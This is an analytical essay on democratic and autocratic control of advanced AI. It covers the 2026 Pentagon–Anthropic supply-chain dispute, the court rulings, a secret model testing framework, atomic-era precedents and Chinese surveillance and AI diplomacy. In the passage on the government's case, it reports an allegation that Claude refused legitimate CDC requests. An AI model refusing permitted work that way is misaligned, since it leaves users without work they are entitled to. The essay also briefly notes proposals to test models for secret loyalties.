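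When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop the rest of the government from working with it. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

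Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

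Congress passed the law behind that designation in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The department's 2012 instructions describe those adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The government's case

The administration had a serious argument from democracy. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces. If a company could decide which lawful operations its technology supports, it would have power over national defence that voters never gave it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty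 created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The government also made a technical argument. Its lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin in July that the army can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do this with an AI model. Each new version might contain a guardrail the developer had not disclosed, he argued, so the department had to be able to trust the developer. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing (Parloff, 2026), reports that Harlow's reasons for distrust went beyond the contract dispute and Anthropic's public criticism. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that Claude had once refused legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He also mentioned doubts about how the company safeguarded classified details, and an internal company message hostile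 to the department's leaders.

The first argument is stronger than the second. A private veto over the military would itself be a concentration of power, and people who worry about AI companies should not welcome it just because they like how one company used it. But the department could have avoided any veto without forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic. It could have bought from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

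On the technical argument, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its original memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. The problem at the CDC arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it.

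### What the courts did

Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded the law he relied on, which lets him exclude a supplier from certain military systems but not ban it from other agencies or forbid every defence contractor to deal with it.

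She relied partly on the government's own conduct. The entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, completed after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which made it hard to believe they thought the company was a saboteur.

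Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, passed in 2018, which only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, could review. That court was much more deferential to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. She did not think that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress had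 in mind.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and as of November the court had not decided whether to do so, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Lin's ruling on the other designation remains in effect.

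This dispute gives supporters of the asymmetry claim a good deal of evidence. An American company publicly defied the president and the military, sued them, obtained their internal emails and won in one court. It is still in business and still refuses to allow the two uses.

But the government also got much of what it wanted. The department kept removing Claude from its systems while the cases continued. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many stop, they will bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth announced in February, which the government's lawyers admit he had no authority to impose.

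The majority's reasoning matters more for the future than the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, during the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted. Both treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the defence secretary. AI will probably remain hard to inspect as it becomes more powerful, and its military importance will grow. If judges defer more as the stakes rise, they will defer most when the government is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

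### The June order and the testing framework

Lin could judge the reasons for blacklisting Anthropic because the lawsuit forced the government to produce them. The public knows much less about how the administration decides which models companies may release.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.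 In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

A government can have the power to stop the release of a dangerous model without abusing that power. In his June essay, Amodei himself proposed giving the government this authority. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

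The existing arrangement gives the government much of this power without public rules. The administration, which had called Anthropic a "radical left" company, was able to take the company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. It may have had good reasons, but because the framework is secret, competitors, journalists and members of Congress have little to check them against. A national project would be far more secretive, and its supporters regard that secrecy as one of its advantages.

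### Who else resisted

Federal agencies were a weak check. The law Hegseth cited gave him no power over them, and Trump announced his order on social media without a written finding to support it, but they began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended access to Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. The agencies changed course after a judge intervened, and by July most were working with Anthropic. The company's lawyer knew of only two that had paused contracts.

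The response was broader outside the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their competitor. So did 149 former judges, several former heads of the armed services, a group of Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. The court record lists only one brief on the government's side, from Thayer. After the September ruling, CCIA, an industry association whose members sell to the government, said it was concerned (*Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

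The companies were less united than their employees. Hours after the Pentagon said it would break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI. When there are several laboratories, one can refuse on principle, but the government can then find another supplier. In a single national project, there would be no independent company to refuse. An employee could still resign or go to the press, though going to the press would risk prosecution if the work was secret.

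Congress's most useful contribution was the set of limits it had written into the law in 2010, sixteen years earlier. Lin could rule against Hegseth because those limits required the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain the designation to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered.

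Voters had their first national chance to respond in the midterm elections of November 2026, more than eight months after the announcements. They could change who sat in Congress, but neither Trump nor Hegseth was on the ballot. The next presidential election is not until 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to be better than the best human researchers before then.

Perhaps the greatest weakness of all these checks is that they are slow. Lin issued her first injunction about a month after the February announcements and her judgment after six months, which is fast for a federal court, but agencies had cut off Claude within hours. The delay did limited damage because Anthropic had other customers and the government's action could be reversed. If a president misused superintelligence, a court that ruled against the president six months later might have no way to reverse the effects.

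### What the CCP's control looks like

China has nothing like this litigation. The CCP appoints court leaders and supervises the courts through its political-legal committees. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief judge, told courts to resist "judicial independence", which he called a false Western idea. Chinese judges often rule against local officials, but they could not order Xi to stop punishing a company for its criticism.

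Private companies are also less independent in China. The Communist Party's rules require any company with at least three party members to have a party organisation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Companies pursue their own interests and lobby officials, but they have no legal protection if the leadership decides against them.

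The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Anthropic dispute began in October 2020, when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they stopped the share sale of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty and did not sue.

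In both countries, the government acted against a technology company whose head had criticised it. There were also good regulatory reasons to investigate Ant and Alibaba, just as the Pentagon had some reason to want a supplier without restrictions. The cases differ in what the company could do next. Amodei gave interviews, hired lawyers and kept publishing essays about the dangers of AI in government hands. The government submitted one of these essays, in which he ranked democracies just below the CCP as a threat, as evidence in court.

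The limits on China's top leader have also weakened. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Xi began a third term in 2023. The presidency matters less than the party leadership, which never had a formal term limit, but the change ended an expectation that leaders would step down after about ten years. The American limit is in the constitution, and removing it would require three-quarters of the states to agree.

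Chinese leaders still face some constraints, because they need officials to carry out policy and citizens to go to work. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against strict Covid controls, and the government abandoned most of the controls the following month, though economic pressure and the spread of the virus also played a part. This kind of check depends on the state's need for people, so automation would threaten it in China as well as in the United States, and Chinese citizens have few others.

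### What democracy scores add

Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, scores countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties by adding up its analysts' and advisers' answers to 25 questions. In its 2025 report, which covers 2024, the United States scored 84 and China 9.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg surveys thousands of country experts and uses a statistical model to correct for differences in how strictly they rate. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and is more relevant here because it combines the quality of elections with legal and institutional limits on the executive. In 2024, the United States scored about 0.75 and China about 0.04.

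These gaps are far too large to be explained by the scoring method. Freedom House has received much of its money from the American government, and both scores depend on expert judgement, but V-Dem is Swedish and finds the same pattern. The asymmetry claim is clearly right about the level of political freedom.

The trend is less reassuring. The US score fell ten points in fifteen years, from 94 in Freedom House's 2010 edition, while China's stayed near the bottom. The figures for 2024 also predate Trump's second term, so they don't reflect the Anthropic dispute or anything else described here. The level of the score matters most when deciding whom to trust with an AI lead for the next two years, but the trend matters at least as much when considering a permanent monopoly, because whoever governs the United States decades from now would inherit the monopoly.

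Neither score measures how well institutions would stand up to a government with advanced AI. A country with free elections, independent courts and a lively press would score just as high even if its government were about to replace its human soldiers with AI.

### Safeguards, proposed and enacted

The most helpful proposals would keep checks working after AI has replaced the people who provided them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts to examine it for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

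Amodei's proposals for autonomous weapons, government surveillance and citizens' access to AI have a similar purpose. Besides giving judges an off switch for autonomous weapons, he suggests that developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. Congress or the courts could secure the right to good AI advice through existing law, for example by extending the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer.

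Each of these proposals has difficulties. A judge's off switch would work only if the president could not disconnect it and the judge learned of an abuse in time to use it. Weapons trained to recognise legitimate authority would have to settle questions on which Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The right to AI as capable as the government's would be hard to honour if the government's best systems were secret.

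None of these proposals was law when Amodei published them in June 2026. The government could still buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

States have done more, though mainly to control companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, with Anthropic's support, that require AI developers to be more open with the public about safety. These laws do not restrict how the president or the armed forces may use the developers' products.

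That leaves a gap where Anthropic and the administration clashed. Hegseth held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use AI. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it protects Americans only from what the law forbids, and Congress wrote most of the relevant law when mass surveillance required thousands of analysts and an army required soldiers.

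## How each state has used power that others could not check

American courts and elections give people abroad little protection, so foreigners have to judge both states largely by how they have treated those who could not stop them. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs as a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, argues that he asks the wrong question about China. The article says that autocracy concerns a country's internal life, that other countries should care whether a state is "aggressive", and that the United States is far more dangerous by this standard. As evidence, it lists the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, election meddling, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and recent threats to seize Greenland. It says China has "nothing remotely comparable".

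The distinction between how a state treats its own people and how it treats other countries works well for ordinary relations between states. Turkmenistan, for example, is one of the most repressive countries in the world and threatens almost nobody. The distinction works less well for an AI monopoly, because a state that could impose its will on every country would have much the same power over foreigners as it has over its own population. If China held that monopoly, Germans would have good reason to care how the CCP treats Uyghurs. So it matters both how each state behaves towards other countries and how it treats people already in its power.

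### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for a monopoly on advanced AI is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In August 1945 it dropped two on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year, most of them civilians. Holloway concludes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that President Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender, but also believed that the bomb would help him deal with Stalin.

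Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in its podcast *The AI Trilemma* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and that using them became too risky once others did. He therefore thinks that slightly more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising. He is happy for the United States to stay ahead, but worries less about Chinese parity than about criminals and terrorists getting the technology.

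The order of events fits Mallaby's reading, but two bombs dropped within three days at the end of a world war are weak evidence for a general rule. The United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using another bomb. It also used none in the Korean War, when the Soviet arsenal was still small. Fear of retaliation was only one of several restraints. By Holloway's account, American officials found few good targets in Korea and feared that bombing China would widen the war, and their NATO allies strongly opposed using the bomb.

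Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking the Soviet Union before it could attack became widespread after the war, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. The government never adopted the idea. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper written in April 1950, a few months after the monopoly ended, explained why. It argued that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and would leave many people doubting that the war was just. It also argued that atomic bombs alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia.

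The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee reported that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The atomic monopoly gave the United States a large lead, but its main rival could still resist. Truman therefore had a strong practical reason not to attack, and we cannot tell how much the moral reason would have counted without it. He never had to decide whether to attack a rival he could be sure of defeating with few losses. A president with a monopoly on advanced AI might have only a moral reason not to attack.

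The United States also offered to give up its advantage. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and oversee all nuclear research and production. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it much harsher. He added sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the plan had come into effect (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The Soviet counterproposal called for disarmament first and international control afterwards.

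Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the original proposal, thought Baruch's version was never "a basis for agreement". But a fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, as saying decades later that Stalin would never have given it up.

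The offer counts in the Americans' favour because nobody could have forced them to make it, but its terms would have let the United States keep its bombs while everyone else submitted to inspection. Chinese officials would have reason to check any American offer to share control of AI for similarly unequal terms.

The bomb also gained Washington less than it had hoped. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with it. He came closest in July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe, though these planes could not carry atomic weapons. American officials had expected the bomb to make Stalin more willing to compromise. Holloway finds that it made him more cautious about war but more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared looking weak. The bomb did give the Americans enough confidence to promise in 1949 to defend Western Europe.

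The occupation of Japan is better evidence of what Americans do with nearly complete control. American officials drafted the country's constitution and supervised its government, and when the occupation ended in 1952, Japan was a democracy that could disagree with them. The United States also kept military bases there and governed Okinawa until 1972. It wanted a strong Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union, so its interests mostly matched its principles. Even so, it is hard to find a case in which the CCP has let people under its control choose their own government in free elections.

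### Overthrowing governments and influencing elections

The United States treated weaker countries much worse. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched government archives for every American attempt to overthrow a foreign government during the Cold War. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989, about one every seven months. The covert methods included assassinating leaders, sponsoring coups and helping dissidents.

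Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, report that only 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the leader they targeted. The United States was most likely to succeed against weak democracies that were its own allies. The countries it targeted, especially those where the attempt failed, were more likely to suffer a civil war or mass killing afterwards.

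O'Rourke thinks American leaders acted for national security, not ideology, and weighed what they might lose against the chances of success. If she is right, her findings support the symmetry claim, because a Chinese government with the same reach and fears would probably have behaved similarly. Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, doubts that security explains so much. If a country's situation determines its behavior, replacing its leader should make little difference. But if leaders matter enough to be worth a coup, it must also matter who leads the country with the most powerful AI, which helps the asymmetry claim.

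In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016), Dov Levin, another political scientist, counts attempts to influence elections. He includes a case only if a foreign government deliberately tried to help or hurt one side, at significant cost or risk. He counts the millions of dollars that the United States secretly gave a Thai party before the 1969 election, for example, but not praise for a candidate. Between 1946 and 2000, the United States intervened 81 times and the Soviet Union or Russia 36 times. Together they intervened in about one in nine of the world's competitive national elections.

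Levin told WXXI News (2016) that he leaves coups, such as those in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, out of his count. O'Rourke includes some secret support for candidates, so the two counts overlap and should not be added together. Levin's comparison also makes the Soviet Union look better than it should, because for decades it allowed no competitive elections in most of Eastern Europe and so had none there to influence.

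Neither count covers China. Levin explains that researchers have nothing for China comparable to the many documents the United States has declassified or the summaries of Soviet secret files that a KGB archivist smuggled out. His figures therefore show that the United States interfered often, but they can't show whether China interfered less. China is also known to have interfered abroad. Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and a Canadian public inquiry found that China had meddled in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections, though without changing which party won. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* may be right that American interference has been far more extensive, but part of the apparent difference exists because the United States has disclosed more.

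### American force in 2026

The United States has used force against several opponents that could do little to retaliate. Since September 2025, its armed forces have destroyed boats suspected of carrying drugs and killed people on board. *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025) and *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* (Chin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) document these strikes across the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York.

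On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That day, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By the summer the war had alternated among heavy bombing, blockades and tense lulls (Schogol, Slayton and colleagues 2026, *Tracking America’s latest conflict*). In October Trump suggested that he might bomb Iran again and told a rally in Florida that he would turn to Cuba next (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Vows to Turn to Cuba Once Iran Conflict Is Settled*).

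The United States has not attacked North Korea, which is at least as repressive as Maduro's Venezuela or Khamenei's Iran and already has nuclear weapons. A defender of these actions could cite repression and the danger Iran's nuclear programme posed to its neighbours, but both reasons would apply to North Korea too. Mallaby's argument would predict this difference in treatment.

In the Iran war, American forces used the Maven Smart System, AI software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the software existed. A specialist on war at Newcastle University told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and scale would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI.

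Two sources told reporters that the US armed forces had used Claude in the operation against Maduro (Axios, 2026, *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). The armed forces also reportedly used it in Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, hours after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, cites reports that the Pentagon used AI to evaluate whether attacks would be legal.

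In these reports, AI advises people rather than choosing by itself whom to kill. But people can fail to keep up with the machines they are supposed to check, and Defense One (2026) warned that faster AI could outpace planners' ability to validate the data behind an attack. AI also makes attacks cheaper and more likely to succeed. If leaders weigh costs against the chances of success, as O'Rourke argues, a larger lead in AI should make American leaders more willing to use force against countries that cannot retaliate.

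### Xinjiang and Hong Kong

China has committed its worst abuses in places where no other state could intervene. By most outside estimates, the authorities held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial from 2017 in Xinjiang, the far-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres, says they prevented terrorism, and says everyone in them had "graduated" by the end of 2019.

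In Xinjiang, software helped decide whom the police detained. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' visits to people's homes, and flagged anyone it rated as suspicious. When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019, it found that using too much electricity or avoiding one's neighbours could prompt an investigation. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps.

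The Xinjiang campaign still took a great many people. The region advertised about 90,000 security jobs in one year as the campaign began. The software of 2017 could flag suspects but couldn't interrogate them, read all their messages or guard a camp. Anthropic expects frontier AI to be able to do that work.

Hong Kong is a better test of how the CCP treats a promise to outsiders. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China agreed that the territory would keep its own legal system and freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 that punishes subversion and "collusion" with foreigners with up to life in prison. In 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. In November 2024 a court jailed 45 democratic politicians and activists for between four and ten years over an unofficial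 primary election they had organised.

China says that Hong Kong is an internal matter, and it would be under a strict distinction between autocracy at home and aggression abroad. But China had signed a treaty with Britain over Hong Kong, and Britain had no way to enforce it. Any country that made an agreement with an AI monopolist would be in the same position. Hong Kong's national security law is also written to cover anything said against it by anyone, anywhere, and since 2023 the city's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for the arrest of activists living abroad.

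The United States has also abused people in its power. During the Second World War it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Congress waited more than 40 years, until 1988, to apologise and pay each survivor $20,000. But the CCP has offered the Uyghurs no apology or compensation, and people in China cannot safely campaign for either.

### China beyond its borders

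China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it uses force and threats against its neighbours. It claims most of the South China Sea. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that its claim to historic rights there had no legal basis, which China ignored. It has built military bases on artificial islands, and its coast guard regularly rams Philippine boats or fires water cannon at them. In June 2024, Chinese crews with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

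The threat to Taiwan is much more serious. Taiwan is a democracy of 23 million people that the CCP has never governed. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent its permanent separation from China, and since 2022 China's armed forces have repeatedly practised surrounding the island. If China were sure nobody would stop it, it would probably take Taiwan, by force if necessary. So the CCP's autocracy could threaten people outside its control, and after Hong Kong the Taiwanese have little reason to trust a promise of autonomy.

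China also sells surveillance technology abroad. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in 2019 that Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance systems to 63 countries, and American companies had supplied them to 32. Anthropic says that the Chinese exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent.

Researchers disagree about how much difference the exports make. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese facial-recognition AI, above all in years of unrest, and that their political institutions tend to deteriorate at about the same time. They found no such pattern in sales of American AI. But the purchases may not have caused the deterioration, since a government frightened by protests might buy cameras and arrest its opponents in the same year.

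The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that online surveillance, censorship and arrests increased in autocracies after they received technology from the Chinese company Huawei. They found no effect in democracies, which have courts and journalists to limit such abuses. The most likely explanation is that Chinese technology makes repression easier for rulers who already want it but does not turn democracies into dictatorships. This harm is real but smaller than the phrase "exporting authoritarianism" suggests, and American companies could cause some of it if they sold to the same customers.

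### Inability or restraint

China may have intervened abroad less often than the United States only because it had fewer opportunities. The United States spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces in 2024. It has hundreds of military sites abroad, whereas China acknowledges one base, in Djibouti, and shares a facility with Cambodia. China could not have captured Maduro or bombed Iran the way the United States did.

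China has become more forceful in the South China Sea as its navy has grown, but it has been careful where the United States might become involved. Its coast guard uses water cannon on boats from the Philippines, an American ally. Vietnam had no such protector in 1988, when the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a fight over a reef. This fits the view that China is restrained mainly by what others can do to it.

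But inability can't fully explain China's restraint, because China is far stronger than Mongolia, Laos or Nepal and has not invaded any of them. The political scientist Taylor Fravel studied 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17 and used force in six. It often gave up land to weaker neighbours when it needed their help against unrest at home. So the CCP can compromise when this makes its rule safer, but that offers Taiwan little reassurance, because the CCP sees Taiwan's democracy as a challenge to its authority.

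The same doubt applies to American restraint, as Waltz's warning about unbalanced power would suggest. The United States held back in the late 1940s partly because of Soviet armies, and in Korea partly because its allies objected. Neither rival armies nor allied objections would matter much to a state with an AI monopoly.

A monopoly would also remove some reasons for American interference. Many of the coups that O'Rourke counted were attempts to keep governments out of the Soviet camp, and a United States without rivals would have no such fear. The years after the Soviet collapse are a partial test. The United States had no equal, yet in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and no other country could stop it. Electoral interference also continued. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended Levin's earlier data to 2014, adding 25.5 per cent more years and 37.4 per cent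 more interventions. Some of the new cases may be older ones that he had missed, and the total includes Russian interventions, so this doesn't show that American interference increased. But it gives no reason to expect great powers to stop interfering when their main rivalry ends.

### What the records can predict

American presidents of both parties have used force and secret interference against weaker states, so we can be fairly confident that a longer American lead in AI would bring more of both, whoever was in office. China's record makes us equally confident that the CCP will use AI to crush organised opposition among the people it controls. An Iranian could therefore have good reason to fear an American lead more, and a Taiwanese a Chinese one.

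Predictions about how either state would use a monopoly are much weaker, because neither has ever had one. The more power the CCP gains over foreigners, the more relevant its treatment of Xinjiang and Hong Kong becomes to them, which favours the asymmetry claim. But a CCP that no foreign power could threaten might feel less need to repress people, or it might treat critics everywhere as it now treats critics in Hong Kong. The United States might behave as it did in occupied Japan, where it wanted a strong ally, or as it did in Guatemala.

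American misconduct has at least been easier to expose and correct. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, and the following year President Ford banned political assassination. The ban still exists, but American lawyers have generally held that it does not cover killing an enemy commander in war. In 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on the first day of a war the two countries had started.

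## How the argument looks from Beijing and from other countries

Chinese officials can make nearly the same argument for concentrating AI power. They can say that if advanced AI could give one state power that no other could counter, China cannot let the United States be that state, so it must build its own models and chips without depending on anyone else.

Xi Jinping makes part of this argument at home. In April 2025 he spoke at a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. According to the state media summary, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stressed the importance of China achieving superiority in AI and improving its own chips and software. Superiority may mean only a lead, and neither Chinese leaders nor most American ones publicly call for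 a monopoly.

### What Xi tells other countries

Xi talks about sharing when he addresses foreign audiences. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He added that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026, official text).

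Xi did not name that country, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the line about security a "not too subtle dig at the US" in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). Sheehan also points to an initiative Xi launched in 2023, which criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

Chinese officials are more direct when they respond to particular American measures. In October 2025 the United States added more Chinese companies to a list that restricts what American firms may sell them. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls.

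Xi's objection is fair against anyone who argues only from American security, because a Chinese citizen's safety matters as much as an American's. It applies equally to Xi, whose "holistic" concept of national security, introduced in 2014, covers culture, the economy and outer space as well as the armed forces.

The speech also warned against "new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan connects this to what the party calls the Century of Humiliation, when foreign powers could victimise China because it had missed the industrial revolution. Someone who learned that history at school may well see American chip controls as an attempt to repeat it.

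Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in 2026, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* that the Chinese have concluded that technological inferiority is extremely dangerous, and that they take American talk of winning as a wish to keep them down. He thinks Beijing sees Amodei's plan for a dominant coalition of democracies as "they're trying to do it again". Nobody he met spoke of AI as a race, but one person told him, "There could be war." Labenz does not name the people he talked to, and people willing to discuss AI with a visiting American may be friendlier than military leaders. Still, his account fits what Chinese officials say publicly. It describes a security dilemma, in which Americans intend chip controls as a defence and the Chinese see them as a reason to build their own chips.

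### The cooperation body in Shanghai

China's main proposal for governing AI is an international organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang suggested it at the conference a year earlier (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The conference also released a plan, published in English as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that described AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind".

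On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, also joined. The organization is independent of the United Nations (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

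Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan thinks the training could be very modest. He expects China to deliver less than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, because the government has less money now.

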